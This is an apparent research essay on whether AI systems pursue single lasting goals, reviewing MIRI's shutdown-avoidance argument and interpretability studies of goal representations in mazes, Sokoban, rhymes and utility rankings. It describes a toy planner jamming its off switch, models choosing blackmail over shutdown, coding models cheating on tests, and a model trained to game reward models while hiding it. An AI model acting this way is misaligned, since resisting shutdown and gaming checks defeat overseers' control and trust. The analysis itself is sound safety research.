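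That depends on how tiny the chances are. If each term had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being the right kind of concern for people, the chance that at least one of a hundred terms was right would be about 1 in 10,000. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be about 63%. Yudkowsky allows that training on human text may make human values much more likely, but thinks they would remain very unlikely. Amodei's claim about personas suggests better odds, since motivations that come from human writing aren't much like random typing. Counting an AI's goals won't settle this disagreement, which is about where those goals come from.

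### Whether a little concern would be enough

Even 0.01 units could matter, because keeping people alive takes few resources. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If the 100 units stood for the Sun's whole output, 0.01 units would be more than 200,000 times what Earth receives now.

*But why would the AI kill us?* considers the objection that an AI would care about people at least a tiny bit, enough to leave them alone. There are still plenty of horses, for example, because people like them, even though the economy no longer needs them. The post agrees that an AI wouldn't kill us if it enjoyed having us around more than anything it could build from our atoms, but says that making an AI care in that way is a big unsolved problem.

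In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", and they describe what they think could go wrong. The AI could grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it could count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

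The AI's preferences might also interfere with one another. An AI that wanted to preserve people might still change them to suit its other preferences, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites.

So h in the calculation may not be human welfare at all. A formula with separate terms makes concern for people look like something an AI either has, with some weight, or lacks, and it leaves out any interaction between the terms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their examples as illustrations, not predictions, and don't show that a distorted form of concern is more likely than a decent one. But they do show that a positive weight isn't enough to reassure us.

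### One obsession in effect

One defence of Amodei is that an AI can have many goals and still behave monomaniacally. In the first row of the table, for example, the AI values both paperclips and staples but makes only staples. An observer who saw only its factories would say it was obsessed.

More complicated utility functions can have the same result. Suppose the AI also values giant clocks (c), so that its utility is

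log p + log s + 0.01c.

With 100 units of resources, the AI uses 50 for paperclips, 50 for staples and none for clocks. With a million units, it uses 100 each for paperclips and staples and the other 999,800 for clocks. Anyone who had studied the AI only when it had few resources would have described it as making paperclips and staples in equal amounts, and might not have known that clocks were among its goals.

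So "monomaniacal" can fairly describe what such an AI would do with enormous resources, even though it describes the AI's values poorly. How well the word fits depends on how the value of each term grows with resources. If every term is logarithmic, the AI keeps dividing its resources in the same proportions however many it has. Humans also get diminishing returns from many of the things they value, so someone with a thousand times as much money doesn't usually buy a thousand times as much bread.

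Yudkowsky's reply also leaves nostalgebraist's question open. All of these calculations assume that the AI keeps one utility function, U(x), where x is an outcome. If the AI's values depend on its situation, we need U(x, c), where c now stands for the context. The double planner, for example, is as single-minded as the paperclip maker while the light stays the same, but its goal changes when the light does.

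Some people use "monomaniacal" to mean that an AI's goals stay constant. An AI with a hundred goals is monomaniacal in this sense if those goals never change. An AI that drops its only goal every evening is not. Amodei's word "single" suggests he means the number of goals, and Yudkowsky answered him on that basis. Yudkowsky's answer therefore doesn't address people who use "monomaniacal" to mean constancy.

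An AI whose goals keep changing could still be dangerous, since it might seek more resources whichever goal it had at the time. But its behavior over several years would be much harder to predict, and the usual arguments about an AI patiently protecting one goal wouldn't apply unless there were some reason to think its values would settle.

### From outcomes to "the AI's perspective"

People who worry about AI can make a similar mistake in the other direction, by starting from a modest claim about behaviour and drawing a conclusion that depends on what is inside the system. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a general version of this objection, which is that economic pressure and training may well favour goal-directed AI, but it's unclear whether they favour the kind with a zealous drive to control the universe. A utility maximiser would often have that drive,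 but not if its wants were easy to satisfy or concerned only the near future.

*The Problem* is one place to look for this mistake. A few paragraphs after its behavioural definition, MIRI argues that "from the AI's perspective" people who get in the way are obstacles, just as a wall is. Attempts to modify the AI's goals are obstacles too, as is shutting it down, since the AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. MIRI concludes that a capable, goal-oriented AI doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation to treat interference as a threat.

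The maze planner illustrates what this conclusion requires. It scores a route by giving 1 point for cheese and subtracting 0.01 for each step. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the experimenter will switch the planner off before it reaches the cheese, and that a five-step detour would let it jam the switch.

- The direct route takes twelve steps and scores 0.7 − 0.12 = 0.58 on average.
- The route with the detour takes seventeen steps and scores 1 − 0.17 = 0.83.

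The planner jams the switch if the switch is on its map, although nobody gave it any wish to survive. Otherwise, it gives the direct route its usual score of 0.88 and walks past. The reflex agent never jams the switch, since it only follows smells and walls. All three systems may have reached the cheese just as reliably until the experimenter installed the switch, so we couldn't have told from their success which of them would resist.

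MIRI's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from its definition alone. The AI must also represent the fact that people might stop it, and something in it must compare the results of letting them with the results of preventing them. One could avoid the word "perspective" by arguing that plans which keep the AI running tend to work better, so a system that reliably finds effective plans will find those. This argument still assumes that the system chooses among plans and that some of them involve its own off switch.

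### The stadium builder

*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* (2025) makes a related charge. It opens with a joke argument that a stranger probably has more than a million children, because the number of children they have is a whole number that fits in 32 bits, and almost all such numbers are above a million. "Diagnostic dilution" is the mistake of replacing a specific fact (we are counting children) with a vaguer one (we have some 32-bit number) and then forgetting the specific fact.

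An AI that builds football stadiums by itself has to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate over planning permission and stay within its budget, so it will show plenty of goal-directed behaviour. The usual argument is that goal-directed agents tend to eliminate anyone who threatens their goals, so the stadium builder probably will too. One objection is that we learned about the suppliers by imagining what building a stadium involves, and when we imagine it again, we don't find that it involves eliminating anyone. The argument reaches its alarming conclusion by switching from the stadium builder to goal-directed agents in general.

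A commenter tried to work out how much could be lost in this switch. If P stands for probability,

P(long-task AI | goal-directed) ≤ P(safe | goal-directed) / P(safe | long-task AI).

For instance, suppose only 1% of goal-directed agents are safe, but half of the AIs that do long tasks are. Then AIs that do long tasks can make up at most 2% of goal-directed agents. The commenter found such a small share implausible, because an AI that does long tasks is the standard example of a goal-directed agent. The author answered that the set of all possible goal-directed agents is so vast and vaguely defined that any particular useful kind would be a tiny part of it.

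The inequality is correct, but it doesn't settle the question because nobody knows how to count possible agents. The exchange shows that MIRI's argument is incomplete without a reason to think that useful AIs resemble the dangerous majority.

Other commenters offered reasons. One said that a real stadium builder has to cope with squatters, dishonest contractors and hostile officials, so it needs some ability to deal with threats. For a task like eliminating all diseases, it would be much harder to specify which threats the AI may deal with and how. Another argued that a stadium has a completion date, and that an AI told to maximise a stadium's income for ever would have much more reason to take over the economy. The author objected that this assumes the AI has such a goal, when all we know is that it builds stadiums.

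The author considers one way to complete the argument, which is that a sufficiently smart AI with some signs of goal-directedness might generalise and acquire the rest. Tests by Anthropic provide a little evidence for this, because language models told to put their goal above everything else quite often chose blackmail over being shut off. On the other side, the coding models the author had used sometimes cheated on the tests for their code, which suggests that they wanted to pass, but they never tried to persuade users to accept easier specifications or request code they didn't need. This is one person's experience with the models of 2025, so we can infer little from it about later ones, but it shows the kind of evidence that would bear on the question.

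MIRI's best answer is that the same mechanism makes an AI both useful and dangerous. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in a project lasting several years, so an AI that completes such projects must be able to recognise and overcome new kinds of obstacle. A person who wants to stop it is another such obstacle. Behaviour that looks like power-seeking in one context would count as "good hustle" in another, and there is no separate component for bad behaviour that developers could remove.

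This is a good reason to expect a very capable AI to know about the off switch, but a weaker reason to expect the AI to jam it. A construction manager who solves every supplier problem will normally stop work when the client cancels the stadium, because the job was to build it for as long as the client wanted it. If the planner also lost one point for jamming the switch, the detour would score −0.17, so the planner would take the direct route, even though it would be just as good at finding routes.

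MIRI would reply that developers don't know how to instil that exception reliably. It thinks training tends to produce proxies for what developers want, and that these proxies stop working when an AI becomes more intelligent. That may be right, but it's a claim about which goals training produces, and it needs more evidence than the AI's ability to finish building a stadium.

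## Goal representations found inside trained networks

We designed the maze planner to have a number for the value of cheese, but nobody designs the contents of a trained network. To find out whether a network represents a goal, researchers have to work out what its internal activity means and whether its behaviour depends on that activity.

### Reading activity and editing it

Researchers can read a network's activity with a probe, which is a small classifier. They run the network many times and record its activity and a fact of interest, such as which way an agent later leaves a square. Then they train the probe to predict the fact from the activity. The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each possible answer, it multiplies the activity values g by a matching list of weights w and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total.

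For example, suppose the activity is two numbers, g = (2, 1), and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "up" and (0, 1.5) for "left". The scores are 2 and 1.5, so the probe outputs "up".

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In the imaginary mazes, the cheese was always beside a heater during training, so a probe could locate the cheese perfectly in a network that tracked only heaters. A large enough probe may also compute the answer itself. One check is to train the same probe on the network's raw input and see whether it does as well.

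The other method is to edit the activity and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If we add the weights for "left" to g, it becomes (2, 2.5), and the scores become 2 for "up" and 3.75 for "left". This guarantees that the probe now reads "left", but not that the agent turns left. If the agent does turn left, the edited activity helps to control its behaviour, which probing alone can't show.

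A failed edit is harder to interpret because the network may hold the same information in several places, so that changing one copy has no effect. A very strong edit can also change behaviour simply by disrupting the network, whatever information it targets, so a careful study compares its edits with random ones of the same size.

### The coin and the cheese

This research grew out of a finding about behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

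They call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new situation, an agent keeps its skill but pursues something other than the intended goal. They found it in several other games:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went for the gem (89% of the time).
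- An agent earned rewards for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

More varied training helps, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Researchers still use the cheese maze, for example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

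These experiments support the claim that the agents reliably bring about an outcome, though one that nobody intended. They don't show that the agents represent that outcome, since "keep moving right" could be a reflex. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, using the comparison between agents and devices that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed. They state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which the network itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.

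One of their experiments examined a part of the system that doesn't choose actions. The training method uses an "actor", which picks the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming and so helps to train the actor. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, they found that the actor and critic had learned different things from the same reward. The actor walked through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

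### Redirecting the mouse

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inside of one of these mouse networks, which has 3.5 million weights. Alex Turner, who helped originate shard theory, supervised the project. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

They first collected about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between a route to the cheese and a route to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from where the routes split, they correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. Straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for walking distance, which suggests that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close, regardless of the walls.

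They then studied the network's activity about halfway through its layers. The activity at that point consists of 128 "channels", each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activity was highest where the cheese was.

The researchers showed that this activity affects behaviour by editing it in two ways. First, they replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Second, they set a single number in one channel to 5.5. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that corresponded to that number's position in the channel.

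The control was only partial. The mouse was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese also worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese's location and uses that representation to steer the mouse. But the edits changed the represented location, not any value attached to the cheese. They therefore don't distinguish the imaginary planner from the reflex agent, since false information about the cheese's location would redirect the planner and a false smell would redirect the reflex agent.

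Another of their edits came closer to changing the value. They subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activity made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. But this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding the vector didn't make the mouse more likely to go for it. So they found nothing like the planner's v, which an experimenter could turn up or down.

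Mini and colleagues describe the network as having multiple goals that depend on context, which counts against the idea that it has a single objective. It resembles the double planner, except that the distance to the cheese, rather than the light, affects which goal it pursues.

### Plans in a puzzle game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several researchers have studied a kind of network called DRC that plays it well. It has a memory and does several rounds of computation before each move. Its developers trained it by reward alone, without giving it a search procedure or an explicit model of the game.

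In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe had 160 weights and could read only the network's activity for that square, yet it did far better than a similar probe that read the board itself. The combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

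For the editing experiment, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" weights to the activity for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activity at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

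Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a large gap on harder levels between what a probe could read and what an edit could change. The table gives each probe's F1 score (out of 100, lowered by missed cases and false alarms) and how often an edit had the intended effect on the player's action.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked |
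|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Only edits to the direction of each box had a strong effect. They worked in 82.5% of cases when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level. The edits give little support for the idea that the network first decides which box to move next and then acts on that decision, although the F1 scores alone might suggest this.

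In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory directly instead of using probes. They found that 59 of these channels hold the plan. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels the network solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing the same number of plan channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing through a probe. They conclude that the earlier probes had relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan.

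They could also explain how the network builds its plan:

1. Activity appears next to the boxes and targets.
2. Certain weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target.
3. If a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases it, which lets another path emerge.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

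Using this knowledge, the researchers multiplied the network's path-extending weights by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. In the 2024 paper they had tentatively suggested that it doesn't search, because they couldn't find where it stored a value for each plan. They now think that the activity along a path works much like a value. This activity doesn't quite match the reward, which included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, because it doesn't reflect the path's length. The network usually takes short routes because they join up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

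This is the most detailed evidence here that training by reward can produce planning as well as reflexes, but it is more about plans than goals. The edits changed the route a box took to a target, not whether the network sought targets. The network's preference for targets seems to lie partly in the weights that start paths at targets, rather than in a separate value. The results are also little evidence about whether its goals are unified or narrow, because the network only played Sokoban and had nothing else to pursue or give up.

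### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance when writing a couplet, although it produces text one piece at a time and could improvise until it needs the rhyme. They trained a replacement for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used these features to hypothesise how the model reached an output, then tested the hypotheses by editing the original model.

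In their example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model's second line ends with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme. The researchers also tried to make the model plan for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and it ended the line with the planned word in 70% of cases.

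"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may have missed some of its plans. The researchers chose their examples because the method had worked on them, and they report that it gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Later studies suggest that some other models plan this way too, but far from all. *What’s the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku. Ma and Rui, in *Where’s the Plan?*, tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. Probes of the activity at the end of the first line could detect the coming rhyme in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when the researchers edited that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B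 relied on it, so probes alone would have made planning look much more common than it is.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should choose "an" rather than "a" because of that plan. Some models pass this test in simple cases. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

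The rhyme experiments are evidence that a model can represent goals internally on a small scale. While writing one line of verse, the model represents ending with "rabbit" as an outcome and writes towards it. This goal lasts until the end of the line, so the experiments don't show what the model pursues from one conversation to the next.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights, on a task where the goal lasts from start to finish. They gave the model a text grid marking the walls, the agent and the goal, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model reasoned in words, chose one move, and then received the updated grid. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from completely open to maze-like. The model attempted ten grids of each kind ten times each, for a total of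 3,000 runs.

On average, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal, ranging from all of them in open grids to only two thirds in mazes. Reflecting the grid, rotating it, or swapping the agent's starting place with the goal made no significant difference. These results support the claim that the model is reliable within this small world, though less so when the walls are complicated.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

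Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also be partly responsible, because it explains in detail how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Testing the model without those lines would help separate the two explanations.

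To look for an internal map, the researchers recorded the network's activity at the end of the prompt, just before it started reasoning. They trained probes to predict from this activity and a cell's coordinates whether the cell contained the agent, the goal or a wall, or was open. A linear probe was right for only 39.1% of cells in 11 × 11 grids. A non-linear probe, which can combine activity values in more complicated ways, was right for 75.7%, its best result for any size of grid.

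In the decoded map, the probe tends to label several neighbouring cells as the goal, and it often misses walls. Its best predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal are still less than two steps from the true positions on average, even in the largest grids.

If the model acts on this map, the map may explain some of its mistakes. A wrong turn in the real grid could be the right move if the map places the goal one square further left. The researchers therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map.

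They interpret this as evidence that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. These percentages don't establish that, though it may be right. If the decoded map were a perfect copy of the model's own picture, it should explain the model's moves at least as well as the true grid does, but it explains them less well (82.5% against 87%). Some mistakes will also match a wrong map by luck. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a map with random errors would make some bad moves look like good ones. We would need to know how often that happens to judge the 57.9%.

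The researchers attribute the gap to the probe having to choose one location for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate locations, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. But with more locations, any move is more likely to count as optimal.

Probes could also predict some of the model's future moves. A probe correctly predicted the first move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Over the same period, the share of map cells decoded correctly fell from 75% to 60%. Longer plans were harder to decode. The best probe got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line.

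Editing the model's activity gave much weaker support. The researchers took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal first move in common. When they copied activity from one run into the other at one of three layers, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. When they copied the activity in all layers at once, the move always changed. In a control where the best move was the same in both grids, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

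The successful edits are limited evidence of how the model represents its goal, because we would expect them to change its move under any representation. They worked only at the text of the grid or immediately before the model's answer. Copying every layer at the text of the grid gives the rest of the network the same information as showing it the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to copying the answer. The single-layer edits were more informative, and they included the places where the probes had read the map.

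Arghal and colleagues suggest that changing one layer has no effect because the information is spread across layers, and they regard the causal link as an open question. For now, their study partly supports the claim that the network represents the goal's location. The network's activity contains information about where the goal is, and its moves broadly fit that information, but nobody has shown that the network uses this information to choose its moves.

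Even a clear causal link wouldn't show that the model has a lasting goal of reaching the letter G. That goal came from the prompt, and a prompt about train tickets would have given it a different one. The model's tendency to go toward the useless keys, if it comes from training, is a better candidate for something lasting, and it works against the goal in the prompt.

### An objective trained into the weights

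A lasting goal should show up across unrelated conversations. Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained such a goal into a language model, and Lindsey and colleagues then looked for it inside the network.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the language model on fictional documents about a study that found odd biases in these reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The language model also began to satisfy biases that it had only encountered in the documents. For instance, it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and it told people who asked about law to call the emergency services. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy for getting high scores from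 reward models, not just the specific behaviours it was trained on.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these biases. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation with an AI assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without that formatting, only one of the texts activated it, a request to write a poem.

They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

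- The probability that the model would start an extra verse after a poem fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After a question about law schools, it had told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of answers and to vote in 56%. These figures fell to 6% and 0%.

This is the strongest evidence here for a lasting internal goal, because the representation is active across unrelated conversations, suppressing it changes behaviour, and the behaviour extends to cases the training never rewarded. The researchers set out to create this goal, so the experiment shows that a language model can have one but not that ordinary training tends to produce one.

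This result also doesn't show that the network has a single goal. The feature was active when the model played the assistant and almost never otherwise, so the goal seems to belong to that persona and not to the network as a whole. Even within the persona, the goal didn't control everything. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", mainly because of a separate habit it had learned for recipes in general. The bias features also contributed, since suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

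## Whether language models pursue one goal or many

Even a lasting goal, like the one trained into that language model, may not govern everything the network does. To test whether a model pursues a single goal, researchers have to compare its choices across many subjects and situations. The results so far seem to conflict. Some show that preferences are more consistent in larger models, while others show failures that follow no consistent pattern.

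### Fitting one ranking to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

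They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these frequencies. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of each outcome o as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

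Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1, a goldfish 0 and a parking fine −1, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the square root is 1 for every pair. The model should then choose the parrot over the goldfish 84% of the time, the goldfish over the fine 84%, and the parrot over the fine 98%. If it usually chose the fine over the parrot, no set of means could fit all three results. The more comparisons there are, the less likely a single utility function is to fit them all by chance.

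The fit improved steadily with model size. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, since two of the eight possible sets of answers do. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples did.

Several other tests gave similar results:

- Larger models valued gambles more nearly at the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires.
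- In 20 small scenarios, larger models valued a starting situation more in line with how likely it was to lead to a good ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.
- When asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.
- Linear probes could predict the utilities from the network's internal activity, and in larger models they did so almost as well as the fit to the model's own choices.

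The utility functions in Mazeika and colleagues' study are the best evidence that current models have some unity. They are also evidence against a single narrow goal, because they cover hundreds of unrelated outcomes. When the researchers varied the quantity N of some good, a curve of the form a·ln N + b often fitted the utilities very well, meaning that each extra unit mattered less than the one before. For an AI that only wanted to make paperclips, each extra paperclip would matter equally, so the curve would be a straight line.

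They used these curves to calculate the rates at which a model would trade one thing for another. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the comparisons reveal values that don't appear in its direct answers. But it could also mean that the model has no single view on the matter and that its answer depends on the form of the question.

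### Asking in a different way

The way the researchers combined the answers can hide one kind of inconsistency. If a model always answers "A", whatever the options are, each outcome wins whenever it comes first, which averages to 50%. The fitted utility function then rates every outcome as equally good, so the model's habit of choosing "A" looks like indifference between the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues deliberately combined the results from both orders of the options, reasoning that people's judgements also vary with framing. Under this method, a model that always answered "A" would look completely indecisive, but they report that larger models are more decisive and more consistent across variations of the same comparison. Such a habit therefore can't explain the results for the largest models.

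Other changes to the question may matter more. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys of "cultural alignment", which measure how closely a model's answers match those of people from a given culture. They tested three assumptions behind such surveys:

- *Stability*: the result reflects the model and not the design of the survey.
- *Extrapolability*: if a model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will agree with that culture on others.
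- *Steerability*: a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture.

They conclude that survey-based methods have significant limitations and that researchers too often leave out systematic checks for robustness.

This is a serious warning against inferring values from multiple-choice answers, but it doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*. A model could fail to match any human culture consistently and still have a consistent ranking of its own. Being hard to steer might even be a sign that a model's values are unified, since a model with firm values could be hard to talk into someone else's. Stability matters most here, because if GPT-4o's ranking of lives reverses when the question changes from a forced choice to a request for advice, the ranking is a product of the forced-choice format.

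Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer, because the question about the painting wasn't a forced choice between two options. But even the largest models may have named something other than their highest-ranked option in up to 40% of such questions. The probes don't settle the matter either, because the model may not use the information they detect.

A utility function can fit a model's choices perfectly in one setting even if the model doesn't pursue the same goal in others. A hypothetical model might rank honesty above kindness and kindness above speed when it answers multiple-choice questions, but reverse that ranking when it writes emails. Its preferences would have no cycles in either setting, and a utility function would fit each ranking perfectly. A researcher who used only multiple-choice questions would miss the second ranking, and one who pooled the two sets of answers would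 find that the model looked indifferent between all three.

### Consistent and scattered mistakes

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", in which more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and a single goal describes their behaviour less well. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, well-known humans, non-human beings and organisations by intelligence, and a different group to rank them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, though. People know far more about a famous person's conflicting projects than about a beetle's, so the famous person may just seem less coherent.

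Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

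Suppose three agents each try four times to book a train that gets someone to Leeds at exactly noon. A negative number means the train arrives early.

| Agent | Minutes late | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at one o'clock | 50, 70, 50, 70 | 3,600 | 100 | 3,700 | 3% |
| Books erratically | −60, 60, −60, 60 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 100% |
| Aims at ten past twelve | 0, 20, 0, 20 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

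The agent that aims at one o'clock and the agent that books erratically are almost equally bad, but for different reasons. Correcting the target time could fix the first agent but not the second, whose bookings already average noon.

The agent that aims at ten past twelve is just as consistent as the one that aims at one o'clock, since both have a variance of 100. The first has a far higher error-incoherence only because it has less bias. A better model may therefore score as more incoherent because it has stopped making most of its systematic mistakes, even if it is no more erratic than before.

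Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. They used a probability-based version of the formula for multiple-choice questions and recorded which automated tests each programming solution passed.

In every setting, mistakes were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer. This could be partly because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about as accurate. Programming attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

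Thinking for longer does not necessarily make a model erratic. A model may reason at length on a particular attempt because that attempt has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that the larger budget gives models more chances to correct themselves.

The mistakes of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions but less coherent on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell faster than variance on those questions, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

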